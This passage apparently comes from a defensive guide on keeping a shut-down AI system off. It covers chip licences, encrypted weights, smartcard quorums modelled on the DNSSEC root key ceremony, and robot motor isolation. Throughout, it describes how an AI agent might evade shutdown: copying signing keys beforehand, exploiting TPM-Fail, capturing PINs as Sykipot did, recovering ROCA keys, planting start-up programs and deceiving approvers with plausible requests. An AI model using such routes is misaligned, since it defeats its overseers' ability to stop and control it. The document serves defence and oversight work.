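As of April 2026, Ansari classified off-switches built into chips as plausible but without working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop licensing hardware, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a more optimistic assessment of flexHEG, suggesting that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

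Some of the necessary parts are already on sale. The H100 verifies its own firmware, blocks older versions and supports remote attestation. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence. Buyers are also beginning to ask for more security features. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tells organisations to write a root of trust, attestation and tamper protection into their contracts for AI chips, and to do so during the design phase, because manufacturers can't add these features to a finished chip. El-Hadedy's gate is the nearest working example of per-job approval, but it protects a small accelerator whose owner controls the whole system.

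US legislation is moving towards tracking chips without requiring licences. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional negotiators cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill in December 2026. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the act requires "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An operator who wants boot authorisation soon will therefore have to build it from encrypted weights and a key server.

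### How long a licence should last

A longer-lasting licence keeps a chip working through a longer network failure, but also lets it run for longer after people withdraw permission. Suppose a chip is always busy, and an authoriser fills its allowance and then tops it up at regular intervals, adding only what the chip has used.

| Full allowance | Topped up every | Outage it is certain to survive | Longest run after approvals stop |
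|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 days | 7 days |

A one-hour allowance could let an ordinary network fault stop a whole data centre, while a seven-day allowance could let a stolen chip work for a week. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup for delivering new licences.

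The longest run in the table applies only if the power stays on. In Petrie's 2025 design, a power cut resets the allowance to zero, so an operator who can unplug the machine can cancel any licence immediately. Licence length matters mainly for machines that nobody responsible can reach. It also matters for idle machines, because the allowance counts operations rather than time, so a chip with a day's allowance, left switched on but unused, could still do a day's work a month later.

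### How permission schemes fail

Researchers have broken several of the chips that these schemes rely on. Most of the attacks required physical access.

| Attack | Made public | Access needed | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail | November 2019 | Software on the machine, or in one test a network connection | Signing keys in some Intel and STMicroelectronics TPMs |
| Reading the TPM's wiring | 2019 and later | Probes on the circuit board | The disk key on its way to the processor |
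| faulTPM | 2023 | Two to three hours with the machine | Everything stored in an AMD firmware TPM |
| Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail | September and October 2025 | A device fitted to the memory connection | Protected memory or attestation keys on Intel and AMD processors |

A TPM that is a separate chip has to send the released key across the circuit board, and on many computers it sends the key unencrypted. In 2024 a researcher known as stacksmashing read a BitLocker key from an older Lenovo laptop in under a minute with about $10 of equipment. Requiring a PIN defeats this attack on a stolen machine, because the TPM doesn't release the key without it. Encrypting the connection between the TPM and the processor also helps if the software supports it.

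Many processors run the TPM as firmware inside the processor itself, so an attacker has no external wiring to read. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted everything held by the firmware TPM on AMD processors by disturbing the supply voltage. They could then guess PINs without the TPM's limit on attempts, so a short PIN gave little protection. They concluded that once someone had broken the TPM, a good passphrase with no TPM would be safer than a TPM and PIN.

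Many server processors have **trusted execution hardware**, which can run software in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The processor encrypts the memory outside it. In 2025 researchers placed small devices between the processor and its memory and exploited weaknesses in that encryption. The device for the Battering RAM attack cost about $50, and the equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost under $1,000. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their designs resist physical attacks of this kind.

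In the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, researchers also obtained keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. With such a key, someone could make an unprotected computer pass as a protected one, and an automatic key server would send it the key that decrypts the weights. The forged request would look normal, so it might fool a human approver too. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by well-resourced states. A university laboratory or a dishonest technician could afford the 2025 attacks.

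For a system that is off, the physical attacks matter only if a thief or an insider might carry them out, and the main defences are locked rooms and inspections. TPM-Fail can run as ordinary software, so an AI agent could have used it before the shutdown. Manufacturers issued new firmware, but a signing key used on an unpatched machine also needs replacing because it may already have been stolen.

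These safeguards can also fail without an attack on a chip. Encryption doesn't help if an unencrypted copy of the weights remains, for example in a hibernation file or a temporary folder. The authoriser may also approve every request. Petrie's blocks would generate billions of requests a day across a million chips, so software would have to sign them. Even his simpler firmware scheme allows immediate signatures for chips on an approved list. People then decide which chips stay on the list, and a shutdown isn't complete until someone removes the machine's chips from it. An operator can test this by requesting a start for a machine that should be off and checking that the authoriser refuses.

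### Central control and sabotage

Whoever controls the approvals can also stop legitimate work. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since many countries would not accept chips that a foreign government could switch off. O'Gara and colleagues add that regulators with this much power could restrict innovation or personal freedoms. An early version of the US bill asked officials to assess kill switches. In response, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that an attacker who could misuse such a switch might disable a great many chips at once.

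Supporters of these designs reply that no single party needs to hold the power. Petrie and colleagues would let a group of states control flexHEG's rules together, and would publish the design so that anyone could inspect it. Their design also keeps the circuit that erases the keys separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the erasure remotely. But Ansari notes that nobody has worked out shared control in detail, including what happens when one party doesn't respond. Shared control makes misuse harder but can also give each member more power to block a legitimate start.

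If a saboteur destroyed every copy of the authoriser's private key, chips built to Petrie's design would stop for good once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, though each one is another copy to protect from theft. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from a stolen key. A fault in the blocks could also stop legitimate users from running their chips, and nobody can repair a circuit after manufacture.

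These objections are strongest when one country or company would control chips that belong to others. They matter much less when an organisation encrypts its own weights and holds its own keys, because this gives it no power over anyone else. It still has to plan for sabotage and accidents, since losing the key server stops every machine that depends on it from loading its model. That failure is safe for an AI system that is supposed to stay off, but it could be dangerous for a hospital's diagnostic system. Manual approval therefore belongs on machines where an unwanted start would do more harm than a failure to start.

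## Keeping the authorising keys on smartcards

If the approver keeps the private key that signs start approvals in a file on an office computer, anyone who copies the file can approve starts from then on, and the approver may never notice. An AI agent with access to that computer could have sent a copy to another system before the shutdown. A smartcard prevents this copying because its chip generates the key pair itself and has no command that outputs the private key. A program that needs a signature has to request it from the card.

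### How a card approves a start

Suppose server 12 has requested the key to its encrypted weights from a key server, and the request is awaiting a person's approval.

1. The key server generates a nonce, *n*, and displays it with the server's identity, the hash of its start-up software and the hash of the weights. Together these form the message *m*.
2. The holder inserts the card into a reader and enters a PIN, which the card checks.
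3. The holder's computer sends H(*m*) to the card. The card computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)) and returns only *s*.
4. The key server runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) with the public key it has on record for that card and confirms that *n* is the number it just issued.

The PIN protects a stolen card. Many cards lock after three wrong guesses, so a thief has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. The PIN gives much less protection against malicious software on the computer where the holder types it, because the software can record the PIN and send it to the card again. Many cards also sign any number of messages after accepting the PIN once.

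Some tokens, small USB devices that do the same job as a smartcard, require the holder to touch a metal contact before each signature. Software can't touch the contact, so it can't collect signatures while the holder is away. It can still wait until the holder expects to touch the token, then substitute a different request for the one the holder meant to sign.

Nobody can misuse the card remotely once it is out of the reader, but removing it doesn't cancel earlier signatures or stop a server that is already running. An operator could program the server to stop when the card is removed, but then the card would have to stay in a reader for the whole run, exposed to any software on that computer. For approving starts, it's better to insert the card, sign once and put it away.

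A hardware security module (HSM) is a larger device for the same purpose. It holds many keys and signs far faster than a card, and better models erase their keys if someone opens the case. It can also make an encrypted backup of a key, whereas a key generated on a card normally exists nowhere else. But an HSM usually stays switched on and connected to a server, so any program with the right credentials can request signatures at any time. If people are supposed to approve each start, the HSM should be set to sign only after they have presented their own cards.

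### Three holders out of five

With a single card, one person can start the system alone, and nobody can start it if that person is ill. Requiring a quorum of cardholders helps with both problems. Petrie recommends a quorum for the key that signs his proposed chip licences, so that several independent parties must cooperate to use it.

Consider five holders, any three of whom can approve a start. If each card has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker controls at least three is

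10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012

That is about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single card. Availability improves too. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, at least three of the five are reachable 99.1% of the time.

| Holders needed, out of five | Chance that an attacker has enough cards | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
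| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59.0% |

Requiring three cardholders is sensible for a service people depend on. Requiring four may be better for a system meant to stay off, since failing to find enough holders one time in twelve only delays a start.

There are two common ways to build a quorum. Each holder can have a separate key, and the machine that checks approvals counts valid signatures from different keys on the same message. Alternatively, an administrator can split one private key, *k*, into shares. In Shamir's method, the administrator picks random numbers *a* and *b* and gives holder *i* the value of

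*f*(*i*) = *k* + *ai* + *bi*²

with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore *k* = *f*(0). Two points reveal nothing, because for every possible value of *k* there is a curve that passes through them.

To use a split key, the holders have to reassemble it on some device, and whoever controls that device can keep a copy. Separate signatures avoid this and also record who approved, but the operator has to protect the list of accepted public keys. Anyone who can edit that list can add the keys of three cards of their own, so changing it should require the same quorum as starting the system.

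A lost card can make a quorum easier to subvert or harder to assemble. If a thief has one of the five cards and its PIN, only two of the other four need to fail, and the chance of that is 1.4%, twelve times the original figure. If the card is simply missing, the remaining four holders can form a quorum 94.8% of the time instead of 99.1%, and if three cards are missing, no quorum is possible. Holders therefore have to report losses at once, and someone should check regularly that every card still exists.

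### One message to all five holders

All these figures assume that the cards fail independently. Thefts are probably close to independent if the holders live in different cities, but deceptions aren't, because an attacker can send the same message to every holder.

An email that appears to come from the chief executive might say that a hospital urgently needs server 12. If the email has a 5% chance of fooling all the holders and otherwise fools none, each holder still has a 5% chance of approving wrongly, as before. But the quorum now also fails 5% of the time, 43 times as often as in the independent case, so the four extra holders add no protection against this email.

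Real people would differ more than this, but that doesn't always help. A majority quorum protects well against attacks that usually fail on a single holder, but it is slightly easier to fool than a single holder when the attack usually works. If the message has a 50% chance of convincing each holder independently, three or more of the five approve 50% of the time. If the chance is 80%, they approve 94% of the time.

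If all five holders' cards contain the same chip, one flaw in that chip compromises all of them. The operator would need at least three manufacturers, supplying two, two and one of the cards, to prevent a flaw in one manufacturer's product from compromising three cards.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented quorum protects the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates internet names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the directory, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. PTI, an affiliate of the internet coordinating body ICANN, keeps that key in HSMs in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. PTI normally uses the key at four ceremonies a year, each producing three months of signatures.

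PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to reach and activate the key.

| Role | People needed | What they make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Entry to the safe room, together with the witness |
| Internal witness | 1 | Entry to the safe room, together with the administrator |
| Safe security controllers | 2, one from each of two pairs | Opening the safes |
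| Crypto officers | 3 of 7 | Opening the deposit boxes that hold the activation cards |

The officers come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. They keep the physical keys to their deposit boxes, while the cards stay inside the boxes. At a ceremony, they insert their cards into the HSM one at a time, and enough of them must stay in the room while the HSM is active. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), which PTI publishes under the name IANA, sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every card. Because the PIN is public, protection comes from the safes, the boxes and the people watching. A public PIN seems reasonable for cards used a few times a year, where a forgotten PIN might be the greater danger, but it would be a poor rule for a card that someone carries home.

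Seven other outsiders hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild the key. Each has to prove once a year that they still have their share.

PTI designed these combinations so that the chance of a colluding group is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. Three of seven officers would not be enough alone, because the chance that three or more are dishonest is about 0.4%. Requiring the other four people as well lowers the chance that a complete set is dishonest to about 1 in 11 million, if the ceremony depends on one particular administrator and one particular witness. This calculation again assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent, so it is little help in estimating the risk of a deception that fools everyone in the room.

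The barriers have also locked out authorised staff. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found that they couldn't open one of the two safes. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) reports that a locking mechanism would not retract. PTI considered moving the ceremony to Virginia, as Davies (2020) told participants in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, but decided to repair the safe. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020), and PTI held the ceremony on 16 February, four days late. The failure exposed nothing, but it showed how long such a safe withstands a professional who can work undisturbed.

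Two months later, the pandemic kept the officers at home. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four outside representatives sent their deposit-box keys to PTI, and staff stood in for them. The staff also produced nine months of signatures instead of three, in case nobody could travel. A single cause had made the holders unavailable at once, just as a single cause can compromise the security of several holders at once.

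PTI has since written down what to do if it happens again. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), if the officers are unavailable and the existing signatures are about to expire, staff film the event and drill open the deposit boxes. They then use the published PIN to activate the HSM. The outside officers can therefore no longer prevent a signature in an emergency, and the protection is a recording that others can examine afterwards.

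PTI needs this override because the directory's signatures expire, and many users would lose access to websites if nobody renewed them. An AI system that is supposed to be off has no such deadline. A missed ceremony leaves it off, so its operator can omit the override. Signing start approvals in advance is also unsuitable, because each one needs a fresh nonce.

### Replacing a key while machines are off

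The root key changed for the second time in October 2026. PTI generated the new key, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. ICANN says the new key was delayed partly by the pandemic and partly by a change of HSM, which led PTI to abandon a key it had generated in 2023. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, must observe a new key for 30 days before they trust it automatically. More than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted KSK-2024 before the switch.

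KSK-2024 began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. The old key, KSK-2017, no longer signs anything but remains valid. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules its revocation for 11 January 2027 and its removal from the directory for 22 March. PTI plans to delete KSK-2017's private key at a ceremony in April.

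A resolver that had been in mechanical off since 2024 would have missed all of this and would still trust only the old key. The same problem affects start approvals if the machine checks the signatures itself. If an organisation replaces its five approvers while a server is locked out, the server will accept the five old cards and reject the new ones when the power returns. The organisation should therefore collect and destroy old cards when it replaces them, and a technician should install the new public keys on site before anyone requests a start.

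### An older case of divided authority

From the early 1960s, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code from higher command. The original worry was that allied troops or a rogue officer might seize a weapon stationed in Europe. With the locks, the weapon and the code to arm it were held by different people. Later versions disabled the weapon after several wrong codes, much as a smartcard locks after several wrong PINs.

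Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set a comparable lock on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied ever using that code. Either way, people who must be ready to act have a reason to make a lock easy to open, and an operator should expect staff responsible for keeping a service running to have the same incentive.

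### Attacks on cards and readers

| Failure | Made public | Access needed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sykipot | January 2012 | Malicious software on the holder's computer while the card is in its reader | Remove the card after use; require a touch; use a dedicated computer |
| ROCA | October 2017 | The public key only | Replace the keys |
| EUCLEAK | September 2024 | The token itself, opened, with laboratory equipment | Replace the token |
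| Relay | Shown on payment cards in 2007 | A false reader, or a device close to a contactless card | A trusted reader; strict time limits on replies |
| Lost card | – | The card and its PIN | Remove its public key from the accepted list |
| Emergency override | – | Whatever the override requires | Leave it out, or give it a quorum of its own |

The security company AlienVault reported the Sykipot attack, in which criminals or spies sent infected email attachments to people who used US Defense Department smartcards. The software recorded the PIN as the victim typed it, waited until the card was in the reader, and then used both to log in to protected systems without extracting the private key. An AI agent with control of an approver's computer could have done the same before the shutdown, and another agent still running could do it afterwards. A reader with its own keypad hides the PIN from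 the computer but doesn't stop software from using a card that the holder has already unlocked.

ROCA was worse in one respect, because an attacker didn't need to go near the card. An RSA key, a common type of signing key, relies on two large secret prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found that a software library from the chip maker Infineon generated these primes in the form

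*p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is a known product of small primes. This left so few possibilities that someone could work back from the public key to the private one. For a 2,048-bit key, the researchers estimated a worst case of about 140 processor-years and $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. A thousand processors would finish in under two months.

If a card had the ROCA flaw, an AI agent could have read the card's public key from the server's disk and passed it to another system, which could then have computed the private key while the server was off. The same attack would have defeated the quorum if all the cards had the flaw.

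Estonia had put affected chips in about 750,000 national identity cards, which people use to sign contracts and log in to government services. The government closed its public directory of the cards' public keys to slow any attack, and in November 2017 it suspended the affected certificates. Owners could switch their cards to a different type of key online or at an office. If the cards had supported only one key type, Estonia would have had to replace them all.

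EUCLEAK affected that other type of key, again through a flaw in an Infineon library. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab found that the time taken by one step in signing varied slightly with a secret number. Using about €11,000 of equipment, he opened a YubiKey 5, a USB token, measured its electromagnetic emissions while it signed, and calculated the private key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 security certifications. Yubico had already replaced the library in new tokens, but owners can't update the firmware of old ones. Like other laboratory attacks, this one matters only if an insider or thief can borrow a token, and tamper-evident bags like those PTI uses would help reveal that.

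In a relay attack, the card works correctly and signs a genuine request, but for the wrong transaction. Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch at the University of Cambridge demonstrated this with payment cards. A customer put a card into a false terminal to pay for something cheap, and the terminal relayed the messages by radio to an accomplice who was buying something expensive elsewhere. A nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker forwards the current one and returns the card's answer immediately. Drimer and Murdoch proposed timing the replies precisely enough to detect a distant card. An organisation that approves a few starts a month can more easily keep one reader in a locked room and accept signatures only from there.

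### When the holder signs the wrong thing

The remaining attacks target the cardholder rather than the card or the reader, and they take two forms that need different remedies. The holder may sign a request that a compromised screen has misdescribed, or may be persuaded to approve a request they understand correctly.

In February 2025 attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve large transfers. Each signer used a hardware wallet, a device that keeps a signing key much as a smartcard does. The attackers altered the web page on which the signers reviewed transactions, so that it showed a routine transfer while the wallets received one that handed over control of the funds. No device leaked a key, but all the required signers relied on the same false page and approved the transaction.

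An approver could sign the wrong request if the computer's screen showed "server 7, maintenance software" while the computer sent the card the hash of a request to start server 12 with the model's weights. An ordinary smartcard has no screen, so the holder can't see which request it is signing.

The main remedy is **an independent display**, a small device with its own screen and buttons. It receives the full request, shows it in readable form, calculates the hash itself and passes that hash to the card. The holder therefore approves what the device shows, even if the office computer displays something else. The Bybit signers' devices had screens but couldn't show such a complicated transaction in a form people could check. A start request is simpler because it names only one machine, one software version and one set of weights. But nobody can recognise a set of weights from its hash, so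 the device needs a list of names and hashes that the AI system could never have edited. Another weakness is that holders stop reading screens that have always been correct.

These safeguards don't help if someone persuades the cardholder to approve a request. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had been suspicious of the original email, but the call convinced him, and he made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. He understood what he was approving, but thought his real colleagues had asked for it.

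Organisations usually rely on three rules for requests to start the system. The requester must give a **written reason** stating who needs the system, for what and until when, so that key holders have specific claims to check. This won't stop a capable language model, which can write a plausible reason as easily as a person can. A **delay** between the request and the last signature, such as a day, gives any holder time to object, and it works best if one objection is enough to stop the process. But if an organisation allows exceptions for emergencies, requesters will claim them, whether real or invented. Holders also confirm the request through a **second channel** that the requester didn't supply, such as a phone number from an old paper list. This fails if the attacker controls that channel too, and cloned voices have made phone calls less reliable.

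The second channel is valuable mostly because it can restore some independence. The message that has an 80% chance of convincing each holder gets past the quorum 94% of the time. If every holder makes a separate check that exposes the fraud nine times in ten, each holder's chance of approving drops to 8% and the quorum's drops to about 0.5%. But if all five phone the same assistant, and the assistant has been fooled, the quorum's chance of approving returns to 94%. Each holder should have a different person to ask, preferably someone on site who can see the machine.

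Threats are harder to check for than lies, since a coerced holder may answer every question correctly. If the holders come from different organisations and cities, an attacker has to threaten several people at once, and keeping their names private makes them harder to find. Some systems accept a duress PIN, which appears to work but silently raises an alarm, though a frightened person may not dare to use it. PTI's arrangement helps here because an officer threatened at home has only a deposit-box key to hand over, while the card is behind a safe, two guarded doors and at least four other people.

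## Separating a robot's control computer from its body

Encrypted weights and smartcards control whether an AI system's software can run. If the system operates a robot, people can also control whether the robot can move, whatever software is running. Engineers do this by separating the control computer from the body in one of two ways.

In off-board control, the computer sits outside the robot, perhaps in a locked server room, and sends commands to the body by cable or radio. The alternative is to keep the computer inside the robot but power the motors through a circuit that the computer cannot close. The computer's commands cannot move the robot until a person closes that circuit.

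### Off-board control and separate motor power

| | Computer outside the body | Computer inside, separate motor circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The link delays every command | Almost none |
| Loss of the link | The body has to stop or balance by itself | The robot can carry on |
| Theft of the robot | The thief gets no weights | The thief gets the weights, so they need encrypting |
| The AI system after the motors lose power | Still running in the server room | Still running inside the robot |

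Delay limits how much of a robot's control can move outside its body. Suppose a radio link usually delivers a command within 20 milliseconds but occasionally stalls for half a second. A wheeled robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 centimetres during the usual delay and 75 centimetres during a stall, and even the longer distance may be tolerable in an empty corridor. A walking robot corrects its balance hundreds of times a second and could fall during the stall. Designers therefore tend to leave balance to a computer in the body and move only the slower planning outside. Such a robot still contains a computer that can move its legs, so its owner needs to know what that computer does when no instructions arrive.

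The usual safeguard against a lost link is a watchdog, a timer that stops the motors unless a valid command arrives in time. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, the wheeled robot would travel 15 centimetres before it began to brake. The designer also has to decide whether the robot should resume its task when the link recovers. If it does, an operator who cuts the link only pauses the robot.

A thief who steals a robot whose control computer is kept elsewhere gets the body without the model. However, the body may accept commands from another computer, including one that runs a copy of the same model. The body can guard against this by accepting only commands that carry a valid cryptographic code. The key for that code should change every time the robot starts, so that commands recorded before a restart don't work after it.

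Cutting a robot's motor power does not turn off the AI system controlling it, which can still send messages, use the network or operate a different robot. Shutting down the computer stops the model, but someone else might still be able to operate the body. A robot that has to stay off therefore needs both steps. Keeping the computer off is easier when it is outside the body, because any safeguard that works on a server also works on it. The body can still have a separate motor circuit.

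### From the stop button to the motor

A factory robot's motor circuit usually begins at a red emergency-stop button that stays down when pressed. Pressing it opens a pair of electrical contacts. A safety relay, a small device that only checks such signals, detects this and cuts the motor power. The control computer may receive a message about the stop but has no part in carrying it out.

The relay can cut the power with a contactor, a heavy switch that an electromagnet holds closed. When the relay stops the magnet's current, a spring pulls the contactor open and disconnects the motors. A broken wire also stops the robot, because it has the same effect as a pressed button.

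Safe torque off does the same job inside the drive, the electronics that power the motor. A drive switches current through transistors in a precise sequence to create the rotating magnetic field that turns the motor. Safe torque off blocks the signals to those transistors, so the motor cannot produce a sustained turning force even though the drive still has power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that this makes external contactors unnecessary and shortens the response time. The protection depends on what controls the blocking signal. If the signal comes from an output of the control computer, the computer's software can restore the motors by changing that output.

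A motor can coast after it loses torque, and Schneider Electric describes safe torque off as a way to prevent an unintended start rather than to stop a motor. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (IEC 60204-1, 2021), the standard for machines' electrical equipment, therefore distinguishes three kinds of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. Category 0 cuts motor power at once. Category 1 uses the power to brake and cuts it when the machine has stopped. Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on.

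The robot moving at 1.5 metres per second stops in half a second and 38 centimetres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If it coasts and friction slows it at a tenth of that rate, it takes 5 seconds and travels 3.75 metres. Category 1 is better for anyone standing in front of it, provided the brakes work. Category 2 does not protect against a control computer that orders another movement, unless a separate safety circuit checks that the robot stays still and cuts the power if it moves.

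### A reset that permits movement without causing it

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) requires an emergency stop to override every other function and to stay in effect until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command may take effect on whatever was stopped. The reset itself must not start the machine, so moving it again requires a separate start command after the reset.

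Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, advises that under this standard a person has to reset the stop at the device where someone triggered it, so a control room cannot reset a whole production line. If the installer followed this rule, an AI agent with full access to the plant's network could command a robot to move but could not reset the stop that prevents it from moving.

Some safety equipment will work even if installers don't set it to wait for a reset before the machine restarts. In the safety software from PLCnext, an industrial control platform, the designer chooses separately whether the machine waits for a reset after the safety controller powers up and whether it waits after someone releases the emergency stop button. A robot could therefore wait for a reset after an emergency stop but become live by itself after a power cut.

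Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop also cannot count as a measure to prevent a machine, such as a robot, from starting unexpectedly. A separate standard, ISO 14118, *Safety of machinery — Prevention of unexpected start-up* (2017), covers that subject. Its definition of unexpected start-up includes start-ups caused by a control fault, by gravity and by power returning after an interruption. It requires machines to have devices that let people isolate them, much as lockout does, and it treats dealing with stored energy as part of isolation.

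Drive makers offer safe torque off as a way to prevent unexpected start-up. ABB's *The Safe torque off function* says the function corresponds to the prevention of unexpected start-up in ISO 14118, which accepts automatic measures for frequent short jobs where full isolation would be impractical. Safe torque off suits a technician who reaches into a robot for two minutes. Isolation is better for a robot that must stay off for months, because with safe torque off the drive still has power and the robot stays still only as long as one signal doesn't change.

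Industrial robots also have their own standard, ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), has sections on unexpected start-up, restart interlocks, loss of power and, for the first time, cybersecurity. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, the revision also adds a normal stop that should not drop the load, partly to keep people from using the emergency stop for everyday purposes. The equipment maker IDEC reports that the second part, on installing robots, has a new section on local control, remote control and a single point of control. Single-point control protects a technician who has taken local control of a robot from start commands sent from elsewhere.

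| Standard | Subject | Current edition |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their installation | 2025 |
| ISO 13850 | Emergency stops | 2015; under review since October 2025 |
| ISO 14118 | Unexpected start-up | 2017; confirmed in 2023 |
| IEC 60204-1 | Electrical equipment of machines | 2016, with a 2021 amendment |

ISO 10218 leaves out many of the robots that an AI system might operate. It doesn't apply to service robots, consumer products or military robots, and it doesn't cover the hazards of driving an arm around on a mobile base.

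### Starting a robot in separate steps

Robotnik's Guardian, a mobile robot, has separate controls for its main supply, motors and computer. Its *System Start-up Manual* gives this sequence.

| Action | What it switches on | What could move afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the power switch | The electrical supply and a "restart" light | Nothing |
| Press "Restart" | Motor power | Nothing on the computer's command, because the computer is off |
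| Press "CPU Start" | The control computer | The robot, once a program sends a command |
| Connect by Wi-Fi or cable | Remote access | The robot, now also on remote command |

This order is convenient for everyday use but poor for a robot whose software is suspect. If an AI agent had set a program to run at start-up before the shutdown, the motors would already have power when the program began. A more cautious operator would keep the robot in emergency stop, start the computer, check what it is running, and only then enable the motors. That should be possible on the Guardian, because its emergency-stop buttons cut power to the motors and other moving parts, while the computer is controlled separately. The manual recommends keeping an emergency-stop button pressed during maintenance.

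To recover from an emergency stop, the operator checks that it is safe to continue, turns the buttons about an eighth of a turn to release them, and presses "Restart". If the computer stayed on during the stop and a program is still sending the command to drive forward, restoring motor power could set the robot moving, although the operator meant only to permit movement. To satisfy ISO 13850, a motor controller can ignore all commands after a reset until it receives an order to stand still and then a new order to move.

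Anyone who can reach these buttons can press them. An owner could fit a key-operated switch in the motor circuit and require boot authorisation for the computer, so that starting the robot requires both a person with the key and the approvers' signatures.

### How a stopped robot starts again

The Awabot One is a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels through which someone elsewhere can see and talk. Awabot tells users to shut it down completely by moving it off its charging dock, plugging in a keyboard and choosing "Shutdown" from a menu. The robot starts again automatically when it is put back on the dock. This is useful when people want it charged and available, but a cleaner who puts it back on the dock would switch it on by accident.

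The robot has two other kinds of shutdown, and neither keeps the whole robot off. A short press of the power button turns off only the head, but the management console then shows the robot as offline. Holding the button for six seconds, which turns many computers off, forces this robot to reboot, and it comes back on its own about five minutes later. Anyone storing such a robot should keep it away from a powered dock and look up what its dock does, since other makers' docks may work the same way.

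A mobile robot runs on its own battery, so opening the building's breaker doesn't cut its power. A battery holding 400 watt-hours, roughly what a large robot dog carries, could run a 10-watt computer for 40 hours with the motors off, and the computer could listen for a radio command the whole time. Removing the battery cuts the computer's power if the robot has only one. Some robots have two so that they can keep running during a battery change, and UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid, which the company presented in 2025, can swap its own batteries.

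**Radio links.** In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface used to set up Wi-Fi on the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robots shared a built-in key, so anyone who extracted it from one could gain full control of another's computer. The attack worked only on a robot that was switched on and within Bluetooth range. A compromised robot could then attack others nearby without further human help. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them as updates.

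Earlier that year, the same researchers had found an undocumented remote-access service on Unitree's older Go1 that could let anyone with the right key access the robots over the internet. In either case, cutting motor power with a hardware switch would have kept an affected robot still but left its computer vulnerable, so an intruder could have changed what the robot would do once someone restored power to the motors. Owners can reduce this risk by installing updates, giving each robot its own key, and removing or disconnecting radios it doesn't need.

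Keeping the control computer outside the robot works as a safeguard only if the robot cannot run the model itself. In June 2025 Google announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements and runs on the robot without a network connection. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, had presented a similar system that February, which runs a 7-billion-parameter model on processors inside the robot. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights would take up 14 gigabytes. Nvidia publishes smaller robot models that anyone can download.

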